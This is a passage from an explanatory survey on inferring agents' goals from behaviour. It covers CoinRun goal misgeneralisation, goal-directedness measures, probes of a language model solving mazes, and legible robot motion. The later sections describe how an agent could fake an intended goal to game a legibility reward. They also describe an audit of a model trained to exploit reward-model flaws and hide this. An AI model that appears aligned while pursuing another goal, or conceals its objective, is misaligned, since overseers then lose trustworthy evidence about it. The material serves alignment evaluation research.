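More than 120 people each practised one of 15 games, played it for 15 minutes and then played a changed version. People improved on 13 of the games, did slightly worse on one and did clearly worse on Ms. Pacman, where the change was a new maze. IMPALA, which handled the changes best of the standard neural networks, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

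The researchers had picked games on which most agents did worse and people seemed likely to do well, so these numbers don't show how common the problem is. Each agent had also trained on only one game, so the results are a poor guide to general-purpose models. A lower score shows that the agent relied on something the change removed, but not whether that was its goal or only a cue.

### Choosing a diagnostic situation

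A *diagnostic situation* is one in which the candidate goals call for different actions. Some are much more informative than others, and an evaluator can estimate this before running a test. For a goal $g$ and the possible outcomes $o$ of a test,

$$\text{expected shift} = \sum_o P(o)\,\big|P(g \mid o) - P(g)\big|$$

This is the average distance by which the result will move the observer's probability for $g$. Suppose the observer gives the coin and the exit 0.50 each and is choosing between four levels (the numbers are invented):

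| Where the coin is | Coin-seeker gets it | Exit-seeker gets it | "Coin" if agent gets it | "Coin" if agent misses it | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the exit | 95% | 95% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| close to the usual route | 95% | 55% | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| on a side ledge | 90% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| somewhere very hard to reach | 20% | 1% | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

With two goals at equal odds and two outcomes, the expected shift is half the difference between the two chances of getting the coin. The side ledge is the best choice. A coin close to the usual route is less useful because an exit-seeker will often bump into it. The coin that is very hard to reach would be just as convincing as the one on the ledge if the agent got it, but even a coin-seeker usually wouldn't. A good test therefore has to make the goals diverge without exceeding what the agent can do. (It also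 has to draw out the agent's usual behaviour, which isn't guaranteed if the agent can recognise a test.)

The choice of test also depends on which goals the observer wants to separate. Moving the coin to a ledge distinguishes "coin" from "exit", but not "reach the wall" from "keep going right". The permeable wall distinguishes the second pair but not the first.

*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) addresses the problem by analysing the environment. Its measure, *worst-case distinctiveness*, is the greatest number of steps an agent can take on a best path to its goal while those steps also fit a best path to another goal. On the earlier grid, with the start at (0,0), the exit at (4,0) and the coin at (4,4), it is four, because an agent seeking the coin can walk east to the exit before turning north and still be on a shortest path to the coin.

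Their remedy is to block some of the agent's moves without lengthening the shortest path to any goal. On this grid, a wall along the north side of the squares from (1,0) to (4,0) would work. The shortest paths to the exit and the coin would still take four and eight steps, but an efficient coin-seeker would have to start by going north, so the worst-case distinctiveness would fall from four to zero.

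The wall also helps with agents that make more mistakes. With the softmax rule and $\beta = 1$, a first step east lowers the probability of "coin" from 0.50 to 0.12, compared with a drop to 0.38 on the open grid. But walls can't help if the coin is at the exit, because the two goals then share every best path. The designer has to move the coin or the exit.

### Goals nobody thought of

These methods can only distinguish between goals that somebody has listed. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, they learned that the agent wasn't simply after coins. If they hadn't also thought of "keep going right" and built a wall to test it, they wouldn't have learned that the agent would go past the end of the level. In Pong, the researchers hid the opponent after reading the agent's decision rules and finding the opponent's paddle in them. Somebody who had only watched the agent win might never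 have thought to try this.

An observer can get some warning that a goal is missing from the list by checking how well the best candidate predicts the behaviour. If the list had contained only "coin" and "wall", 114 runs straight through the wall would have been very unlikely under either goal, and the observer would have had reason to look for another. But the check fails when the missing goal leads to behaviour that a listed goal also predicts well. The agent that went east, east, north, north was heading for a switch, but no other four steps would have been more likely for an agent seeking the coin.

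## How can one tell whether a system pursues a goal at all?

A list of candidate goals may contain no right answer, either because it leaves out the agent's real goal or because the system isn't pursuing anything. A method that must choose among the listed goals will pick one anyway. Suppose that on the earlier grid, with the coin at (4,4) and the exit at (4,0), a system steps east, west, north and south, ending where it started. With equal priors and $\beta = 1$, inverse planning gives the exit a probability of 0.81. The steps are a poor way to reach the exit but a worse way to reach the coin, and the two probabilities must add up to one.

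An observer can add "no goal" to the list of hypotheses. A system that picks its moves at random would produce any given four steps with a probability of 1/256, or 0.0039, compared with 0.0029 for an exit-seeker and 0.0007 for a coin-seeker. With equal priors, the posterior probabilities are 0.52 for random movement, 0.39 for the exit and 0.09 for the coin. But a system can lack a goal without being random. A wind-up toy that turns whenever it hits a wall is predictable, so the observer also needs a hypothesis for simple reactions.

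### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A *device* is a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs. An *agent* is something that tries to maximize a quantity, such as how often it reaches a target. Any system fits either description to some extent, so the question is which one better predicts its behaviour. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, and saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, only reacts to the current position, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights.

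They turn this comparison into a probability with Bayes' rule. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand,

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{M_{\text{agent}}(\tau)}{M_{\text{agent}}(\tau) + M_{\text{device}}(\tau)}$$

$M_{\text{agent}}(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory, averaged over the candidate goals and over different levels of clumsiness. $M_{\text{device}}(\tau)$ is the same probability averaged over the candidate rules. A large set of rules can fit almost any trajectory, but it gives each one little probability, so $M_{\text{device}}(\tau)$ isn't automatically higher than $M_{\text{agent}}(\tau)$.

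Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle chooses each move from what is in front of it and its last move, which allows more than 10<sup>14</sup> different rules. Described as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons and sometimes errs. The scores below are minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each description assigned to the triangle's moves. A lower score is better, and a difference of 1 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

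| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | 0.00 |
| turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | 0.00 |
| went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 1.00 |
| took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | 1.00 |
| headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | 1.00 |
| moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

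The triangle that took 66 steps still counts as an agent because its balloon was hard to reach, and a simple reaction would have been unlikely to reach it. The triangle that changed course counts as an agent only because the calculation allowed for a change of goal. When the calculation didn't allow for one, the triangle's agent score was 92.1, worse than its device score.

The method gave a probability of 0.92 that the random triangle was a device, but neither description predicted its moves well. Giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.6, better than both. The method compared only two families of hypotheses, much as the observer on the grid considered only the coin and the exit.

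The triangle that turned at walls is also a less clear case than its score suggests. The only goals on Orseau and colleagues' list were the four balloons, so the experiment shows only that a simple rule without any intention describes the triangle better than balloon-seeking does. They note that one might be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, and reply that the simple rule describes it well, but they did not test the rule against that goal.

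The result also depends on what counts as a device. If every program counts, so does one that contains a goal and a planner, which needs only a fixed amount of extra code. Evidence for "agent" could then never exceed a fixed limit. Orseau and colleagues suggest avoiding this by giving slow programs a lower prior, since planning takes a lot of computation. They present the final probability as subjective, because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

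### A score for each goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a matter of degree. A system is goal-directed towards a goal to the extent that supposing it pursues that goal helps to predict what it does. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$ in the kind of step-by-step environment used so far, it is

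$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the policy that a softmax agent with the goal $U$ would follow, and $|A|$ is the number of available actions. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts each action, and the second measures how well guessing uniformly at random does. The evaluator picks the $\beta$ that predicts best, so an agent that often makes mistakes can still count as goal-directed. The values inside this softmax rule allow for the agent's own later mistakes, unlike those in the earlier grid example. Softmax is the "maximum entropy" choice because it is the most random of all the policies that achieve a given level of success, so it adds no further assumptions about the agent.

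In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row and smells cheese on the left or the right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best softmax prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing at random gives an average of ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions.

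A mouse that moves at random scores zero. No prediction can beat 50–50 for such a mouse, and a softmax agent with $\beta = 0$ gives that prediction, so the two logarithms cancel. No policy can score below zero, because the evaluator can always choose $\beta = 0$. The score is also zero if nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets the cheese. Doubling every utility does not change the score, because the best $\beta$ is half as large.

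If the evaluator doesn't know which goal to test, the score is the highest that any utility function in a chosen class achieves:

$$\text{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{U \in \mathcal{U}} \text{MEG}_U(\pi)$$

The class can include every function a neural network can express, and the evaluator then trains the network to find the function that best predicts the behaviour. But the class must not include functions that reward the actions themselves. Otherwise, any fixed routine would get the maximum score, because it perfectly serves the goal of making exactly those moves, which is one of the absurd explanations Armstrong and Mindermann describe. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

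Suppose an agent's choices can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one. If the evaluator allows any utility function over each outcome, the agent's goal-directedness score for the earlier outcome is provably at least as high as its score for the later one. An agent working towards an outcome next week will therefore look at least as goal-directed towards the outcome tomorrow through which it acts. This means the evaluator doesn't have to watch indefinitely, but also that a high score doesn't show whether an outcome is the agent's end or only a means.

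MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. In one experiment, they took agents that usually made the best move and replaced a varying share of their moves with random ones. As the share of random moves rose from 10% to 50%, the MEG score for the game's reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20, and the highest score for any goal that a network could find fell from 26.1 to 2.9.

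In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used the best possible policy and enlarged the target from one square to four. The score against the game's reward was 37.8 for one square and between 16.8 and 21.4 for the larger targets. They explain that many policies achieve an easy goal, so achieving it is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score against the best goal found by a network stayed between 32 and 35, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, which the network could treat as a narrower goal. With a single target square, the network's score was 34.3, lower than the 37.8 for the reward itself. The network could presumably have expressed that reward, so the search probably missed the best answer, and they warn that such a search gives only a lower bound.

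### Scoring the intended goal against an unintended one

An evaluator can calculate MEG for the intended goal and for an unintended one from the same behaviour, without asking anyone what the agent seems to want. Suppose an agent has to choose left or right, the exit is always on the right, and every agent follows its aim 90% of the time (the set-up is invented):

| Agent | Where the coin is | Score for "get the coin" | Score for "reach the exit" |
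|---|---|---|---|
| seeks the exit | always on the right | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| seeks the exit | left or right, equally often | 0 | 0.37 |
| seeks the coin | left or right, equally often | 0.37 | 0 |
| avoids the coin | left or right, equally often | 0.37 | 0 |
| moves at random | left or right, equally often | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the two scores is the average logarithm of the factor by which one run favours one goal over the other, using the best-fitting $\beta$ for each goal. A gap of 0.37 is modest for a single run, but ten runs would typically favour the exit by about 40 to 1. A random agent scores zero on both goals, so the evaluator can also see from the scores that neither goal explains its behaviour, which a posterior over the two goals would not reveal.

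The scores in the first row are equal because the coin is always at the exit, so the evaluator still has to find a situation where seeking the coin and seeking the exit lead to different behaviour.

An agent that avoids the coin gets the same score for "get the coin" as one that seeks it, because $\beta$ can be negative and the coin's position predicts both agents' behaviour equally well. This would be a serious flaw in an alignment check. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when the agent does worse than chance on the goal, but they leave this out of their own definition for simplicity.

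A gap can also be misleading when the agent's mistakes don't fit the softmax rule. The CliffWorld agent with 10% random moves was pursuing the game's reward by construction, yet it scored only 2.4 against that reward and 26.1 against a goal produced by the network. An evaluator comparing these scores might conclude that the agent was misaligned. The scores probably came out this way because a softmax agent makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward, whereas this agent was just as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else.

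### Does goal-directedness depend on who measures it?

Rajcic and Søgaard offer technical examples against MacDermott and colleagues' measure. In one, a mouse wanders through a grid that contains no cheese. No strategy can succeed, so a random walk is as good a way to pursue cheese as any other. In another, a stone sits in the grid and cannot move. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes.

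MEG is zero in all three cases, including the black hole case, where Rajcic and Søgaard say only that the measure "maybe" survives, depending on how one models the situation. If every policy has the same utility, the only softmax prediction is a random one, so no behaviour can score above zero. Taking into account how soon the mouse fell in would change the score, but it would also change the goal being measured. Rajcic and Søgaard also object that zero is then the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. That is true, and it is a good reason to treat zero as an absence of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues themselves recommend. A mouse may want cheese, but its movements can't show this in a grid where they don't affect whether it gets any.

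The example with two mice raises a more serious problem. Each mouse sees and responds to the other's decisions, which creates a loop that MEG's diagrams don't allow. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory can handle some of these cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An evaluator can sometimes avoid the problem by fixing one mouse's policy and treating that mouse as part of the other's environment. This won't work if the evaluator wants to know how the two adapt to each other, as with AI agents that negotiate or compete.

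Rajcic and Søgaard use these examples to argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. MacDermott and colleagues can accept that a score shows only how well a model fits a system, because that is how they define goal-directedness. But once the evaluator has fixed the goal, the variables and the environment, the policy's score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies similarly, noting that the measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. The paper adds that a high score shows that maximizing some objective approximates the behaviour well, but not that the objective is the agent's own.

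The choices that come before the calculation are difficult. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something counts as an agent depends on choices such as where to draw its boundary and which variables to use to describe it. For example, suppose a prompt tells a language model to reach a square. If the prompt is part of the agent, the agent's goal is that square, but if the prompt is part of the environment, the goal is closer to "do what the prompt asks". An evaluator who left the instruction out of the variables could miss this second goal. MacDermott and colleagues also advise including the instruction.

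They also acknowledge that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a single early choice takes them to different parts of the environment. A score can therefore support a narrow claim, such as "in these levels, the exit predicts the system's moves better than the coin does", but not "this system has no goal" or "this is what it will pursue everywhere". The narrow claim may be enough for an alignment check to flag a possible problem. Rajcic and Søgaard ask researchers to state the assumptions openly and to use the measures only where those assumptions hold, but they don't call the measures fundamentally misguided.

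### Looking inside a language model

An agent can also score low because it has a goal but can't achieve it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two causes by defining goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities. It first estimates those abilities in controlled settings, then compares the model's behaviour with the best that a model with those abilities could do. By this standard, most of the models it tested were not fully goal-directed.

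In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examine a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a language model OpenAI released in 2025. The model received a maze as rows of text symbols and had to reach the square marked G in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and from open to densely walled.

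The share of moves on a shortest path fell from 97% in the smallest grids to 79% in the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 67% in the densest mazes. Reflecting or rotating a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. This pattern fits a model that pursues the goal but is less able to find shortest paths in larger or denser mazes.

Other mazes contained a key. When the key opened a door on the way to G, the model fetched it and succeeded every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the moves that strayed from a shortest path went towards it. In a maze with two equally short routes, one of which passed over a useless key, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction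 in the prompt didn't always override that association.

The model's behaviour alone didn't show why it took wrong turns in ordinary mazes. It might not have been trying, or it might have misread the maze or planned badly. When Arghal and colleagues hid parts of the maze, the model walked into walls and known dead ends. A stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, also went back and forth needlessly. Arghal and colleagues dropped the version with hidden parts because they couldn't tell a lack of ability from a lack of a goal.

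To find out how the model represented the maze, they trained *probes*, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. Given a square's coordinates and the model's activity just before it started to reason, a probe classified the square as wall, open floor, agent or goal. It was right about 70% of the time. It nearly always labelled the true goal square as the goal, but it often gave neighbouring squares the same label. Its single best guess at the goal square was less than two steps off on average, even in the largest mazes.

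Arghal and colleagues then computed the shortest paths on the map the probe had recovered and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the recovered map. They conclude that many apparent failures came from the model's imprecise representation of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This evidence is suggestive, but the reverse comparison weakens it. Depending on the maze's size, 61% to 87% of the moves that were wrong on the recovered map were right in the real maze. Overall, more of the model's moves were right in the real maze than on the map. So some of the mismatch probably comes from the probe's errors rather than the model's. In the densest mazes, where the model made the most mistakes, only 37% of those mistakes were right on the map. When Arghal and colleagues considered several likely positions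 for the agent and the goal, more moves were right on the map than in the real maze, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

Arghal and colleagues trained another probe to recover the model's next ten moves all at once. Using activity recorded after the model had reasoned, the probe got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 42% using activity from before and 25% for random guessing. Activity from before the reasoning was more useful for predicting longer plans, but even then the probe got all of the first five moves right only 7% of the time. Random guessing would get 0.1%, which is easy to beat because moves along a path often repeat. The model's internal map of the maze also became harder to read after reasoning. They suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the maze towards the next move.

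A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model used the map that the probe recovered, Arghal and colleagues took activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else and copied it into the original run. Copying the activity of a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once always did, but that comes close to showing the model a different maze. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the map guides the model's choices.

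The internal evidence may explain some of the wrong turns, which behaviour alone could not do. It is weaker evidence of which goal the model was pursuing, because the prompt marks the intended goal with a letter, and a model pursuing something else could still keep track of where that letter was. Arghal and colleagues trained their probes on mazes with one goal and no key, where the intended goal was the only obvious target. To test whether a probe can distinguish a goal the model pursues from one it only represents, researchers would need models whose goals they already know, as in audits of models with deliberately planted objectives.

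## Can an agent act so that its goal is easier to read?

A change to the environment, such as the wall on the grid, can help an observer infer an agent's goal. The agent can also help by choosing movements that reveal its goal. For example, someone reaching for one of two glasses that stand close together can curve their hand slightly away from the other glass, so that anyone watching knows sooner which one they want.

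*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of movement. A movement is *legible* if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the correct goal from it. It is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the difference to handwriting. People try to write legibly for others but use their usual scrawl in a diary.

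The legibility score is the probability that the observer gives to the true goal $G^*$, averaged over the movement with more weight on the early part:

$$\text{legibility} = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \text{path up to } t)\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}, \qquad \text{for example } f(t) = T - t$$

Here $T$ is the duration of the whole movement. The predictability score is $e^{-C}$, where $C$ is the cost of the path, such as its length, so the most efficient path scores highest.

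### North first or east first

On the earlier grid, with the coin at (4,4) and the exit at (4,0), the agent went east, east, north, north. It could have gone north, north, east, east instead. Under the same softmax calculation, the probability of "coin" is:

| After step | East, east, north, north | North, north, east, east |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
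| 4 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Plain average | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Average with weights 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Both routes take four steps and end at (2,2). A coin-seeker is equally likely to take either, so the routes are equally predictable. But an exit-seeker would rarely start by going north, so the north-first route rules out the exit almost immediately. The two later steps east fit both goals equally well, so they leave the probability unchanged.

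Dragan and Srinivasa calculate the observer's probabilities slightly differently, from how much longer the path so far makes the whole trip to each goal:

$$P(G \mid \text{path}) \propto \frac{e^{-C(\text{path}) - V_G(\text{here})}}{e^{-V_G(\text{start})}}\,P(G)$$

$V_G$ is the lowest cost of reaching goal $G$ from a given place. By this formula, the observer learns nothing at first when the agent goes east, because going east wastes no steps for either goal. The probabilities are 0.50, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98 for the east-first route and 0.88, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.98 for the north-first route.

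In this grid, the agent can make its goal more legible without taking a longer path, because there are many shortest paths to the coin. A robot arm reaching for an object usually has only one most efficient path, which can look much like the path to another object nearby. The arm can make its goal clearer by curving away from the other object, but that movement is less efficient and less expected.

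### Testing it on people

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching towards one of two objects that stood close together. The reach followed either a more predictable path or a more legible one.

Some participants drew the path they expected, watched the video and rated how well it matched. On average, they rated the predictable path 0.8 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. Dragan and Srinivasa report this difference for the dot and the human but not for HERB. The p-value they print for the human is 0.28, which wouldn't be significant and may be a misprint. When they asked five more people how HERB would reach, all five imagined a different path. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought it would push against that object for support. To move predictably,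 a robot therefore has to know what its particular observer considers efficient.

Other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They scored zero if they were wrong, and if they were right, they scored more for answering earlier. The average score was 6.75 for legible paths and 5.73 for predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for guessing at a random moment. The difference between legible and predictable paths was statistically significant, but the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

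An agent can also exaggerate too much. With two candidate goals, bending further away from the wrong one always raises the calculated score, so maximizing the score sets no limit on the exaggeration. Dragan and Srinivasa tested seven paths for the dot, from the most efficient to a very exaggerated one, on 297 people. People's scores rose up to a moderate amount of exaggeration and then levelled off.

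In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were less confident about the goal when the path was the most exaggerated one than when it was the moderate one, and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object. The formula can't predict this because "neither" isn't on its list of goals. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient the path can be, so that the exaggeration stays within the range where the formula still describes how people judge.

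### What the observer can see

A detour helps an observer infer an agent's goal only if the observer can see what the agent is avoiding. PublicSelf, the model in *Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer*, lets an agent estimate which goal an observer attributes to it, given what the observer can see. *Conveying Intention by Motions With Awareness of Information Asymmetry* (Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues, 2022) uses this model to choose an agent's movements.

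Their agent fetches an apple or a pear in a simulated room. It can see both fruits, but the observer has a fixed view and may see both, one or neither. The agent changes its route only if doing so makes its target clear enough to justify the extra cost. Fukuchi and colleagues compared this agent with one that took the direct route and one that made detours on the assumption that the observer could see everything it saw. Twelve students watched all three and pressed a key when they thought they knew the target:

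| What the observer could see | Direct route | Detour that ignores the observer's view | Route that considers the observer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| both fruits | slow | quick | quick |
| only the target | quick | slow | quick |
| only the other fruit | slow | slow | quick |

When only the target was visible, the agent that didn't account for what the observer could see took a curved route to avoid seeming to want the other fruit. The observer couldn't see that fruit, so the agent seemed to be ignoring the target. When only the other fruit was visible, the direct route initially misled all 12 students. Both kinds of detour reduced these errors, but some students were still wrong.

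When the agent considered the observer's view, people inferred its goal more quickly than with the ordinary detour, but no more accurately, and they didn't rate its intention as any clearer. The study is also very small. Fukuchi and colleagues supplemented it with 695 simulated layouts, in which neural networks played the observer. The agent that considered the observer's view again did better, but only in layouts where the observer knew less than the agent. But networks may not make the same mistakes as people. In the researchers' earlier work, people sometimes doubted that the agent wanted either fruit, which these networks could not do.

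### Speed as a clue to a later goal

A movement can also contain clues about what the agent will do next. A footballer who dribbles faster than she needs to may be telling her teammates that she is about to play a long pass. *Understanding others' distal goals from proximal communicative actions* (Dockendorff, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can read such clues from speed alone.

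Fifty people watched a box slide along a line at different speeds and guessed whether it would end up at a near or a far target, both hidden. The researchers told them that the person moving the box was trying to help others guess. For half the participants, the box slid straight to its target. For the others, it always slid to the middle of the screen and disappeared. A brief introduction had shown this second group that the box would then reappear at one of the targets.

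When the box slid straight to its target, people usually took a fast movement to mean the far target, which fits how people naturally move. When it stopped in the middle, each person still interpreted the speeds fairly consistently, but about half took a fast movement to mean the near target. In a second experiment, 49 people easily told the fast movements from the slow ones, so the disagreement was about what the speeds meant.

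In a third experiment, with 100 people, participants who had first seen the box slide straight to its target were more likely to link speed with distance later. But one group that started with the box stopping in the middle also mostly took fast to mean far, so the groups didn't differ consistently. The box's sudden disappearance may also have hidden the connection between speed and distance. An agent that signals a later goal this way can't assume that observers who notice the signal will agree on its meaning.

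### Recent work with robots

Researchers still use Dragan and Srinivasa's score, including its extra weight on early movement, for example in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026). More recently, they have also studied which goal the robot should make clear. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), people walked back and forth along a hallway while a robot came the other way. A pedestrian in a hallway can already see roughly where the robot is going but needs to know which side it will pass on.

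In the first study, with 45 people, participants moved more smoothly when the robot signalled its passing side than when it signalled its destination, particularly if it kept updating the signal. They also found the robot more competent and less tiring to deal with. In a second study of 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted pedestrians walk smoothly, but their ratings of the robot didn't consistently show a benefit. Ratings alone may therefore miss the effect of legible motion on how people move.

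In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person and a robot jointly control a movement, and the robot has to infer the person's goal. The robot moves in a way that shows which goal it has inferred, so the person can let it take over if the inference is right. Legible motion reduced users' effort by 27% (47% in simulation) but increased the average task time from 9.91 to 11.13 seconds.

Other methods have not yet been tested on people. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a method that lets a designer adjust how legible a robot's movement is, but its experiments used only simulated reaching tasks.

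### Looking as if it has the right goal

In Dragan and Srinivasa's score, $G^*$ is the robot's actual goal, so a high score means that the observer has inferred that goal correctly. A designer who wants an aligned agent might instead set $G^*$ to the intended goal and reward the agent for a high score. The agent would then earn the reward for appearing to have the intended goal, whether or not it has that goal.

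The grid shows how this can go wrong. The table gives the score for "coin" over four complete routes, with weights that fall by one at each step to 1 at the last:

| Route | Where it ends | Steps | Score for "coin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| two east, four north, two east | coin | 8 | 0.65 |
| four north, four east | coin | 8 | 0.95 |
| four east | exit | 4 | 0.29 |
| one north, four east, one south | exit | 6 | 0.80 |

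The last agent goes to the exit but scores higher than the first, which gets the coin. The last agent's single step north suggests that it is seeking the coin, and its next four steps suit both goals, so the observer still infers that the goal is the coin until the end. (This observer judges only the steps and ignores that the agent stops at the exit.) The weighting is partly responsible, because rewarding early clarity also rewards a misleading start. With a plain average, the first agent would score 0.78 and the last 0.75.

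An exit-seeker that pretends to seek the coin takes two extra steps and raises its score by 0.51, so pretending is worthwhile only if a perfect score is worth more than about four steps. With a smaller reward, only a coin-seeker has a reason to start north, which adds no steps to its route, so that move still indicates a coin-seeker. If the reward exceeds that threshold, an exit-seeker also has a reason to start north, and its behaviour can misrepresent its goal. In CoinRun's training levels, an exit-seeker looks like a coin-seeker without taking any extra steps, because the coin is at the exit.

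*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the mathematics of legible motion to deception, and Fukuchi and colleagues point out that an agent with their model could choose actions that make an observer infer a false intention. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes how to plan movements that are either legible or illegible to several observers. Dragan also found that predictable and legible motion increased people's trust in a robot, and that trust would make a misleading agent more dangerous.

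One safeguard is to score the agent against the goal it actually pursues. The last route in the table scores only 0.20 if the true goal is the exit, so an exit-seeker would gain nothing by pretending. This works only if earlier tests have established which goal the agent pursues. Otherwise, the evaluator can measure legibility but leave it out of the reward. The tests should use diagnostic situations and follow the agent to the end of its route, without rewarding it for how it looks along the way.

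Another safeguard is to use observers that the agent wasn't trained on. An agent trained against one observer can learn to exploit that observer's mistakes, much as the most exaggerated paths raised Dragan and Srinivasa's calculated score while making people less confident. New observers, preferably people, could expose this. They would help less with the exit-seeker's step north, because anyone who expects agents to move efficiently could make the same mistake. The evaluator therefore also needs to test the new observers on agents that are known to be misaligned and have been trained to look aligned.

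## Why does reading an agent's goals matter for AI alignment?

An agent can perform well while pursuing an unintended goal, as the CoinRun agent did while the coin was at the end of the level. An agent's behaviour in untested situations depends on the goal it actually pursues. People who oversee the agent therefore need evidence about its goal as well as its performance, even though inferring a goal takes more work than measuring performance and the inference can be wrong.

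One reply is that reliable behaviour in the conditions of use may be enough. If every level the agent will ever play has the coin at the end, it does no harm that the agent is really running for the exit. Suppose it gets the coin in all 300 levels drawn at random from those it will face in use. An agent that failed 1% of the time would manage this only about 5% of the time, so this agent's failure rate is probably below 1%. The evaluator can conclude this without listing candidate goals or assuming anything about how the agent plans.

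The reply is good when the conditions of use don't change and failures do little harm. It is weaker for an agent that keeps getting new tools and instructions, because the old tests are no longer a random sample of what the agent will face. Rare disasters are also a problem, because supporting a failure rate below one in a million in the same way would take about three million runs without a failure.

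Knowing the goal helps most in these cases, but the evaluator inferred it from tested situations too, so applying it elsewhere assumes that the agent will keep the same goal there. The evaluator also can't tell from the goal how competent the agent will be in a new situation. Evaluators should seek both kinds of evidence when they can get them.

An agent's goal also matters after something has gone wrong. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that doesn't notice it is causing harm needs different safeguards from one that notices and carries on.

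### Audits of models with planted objectives

To test whether people can discover a goal that a language model conceals, researchers need a model whose goal they already know. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught it about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model learned to give answers it believed reward models would score highly, and the researchers also trained it not to reveal that it was doing so.

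Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three used their access to the model's internal activity and training data, along with prompts designed to get around the concealment. The fourth team could only converse with the model. Its limited access is a natural explanation for its failure, but one team's result isn't enough to show that access made the difference.

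One technique from this audit is to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to conceal something when it replies may still reveal it when it writes as the user.

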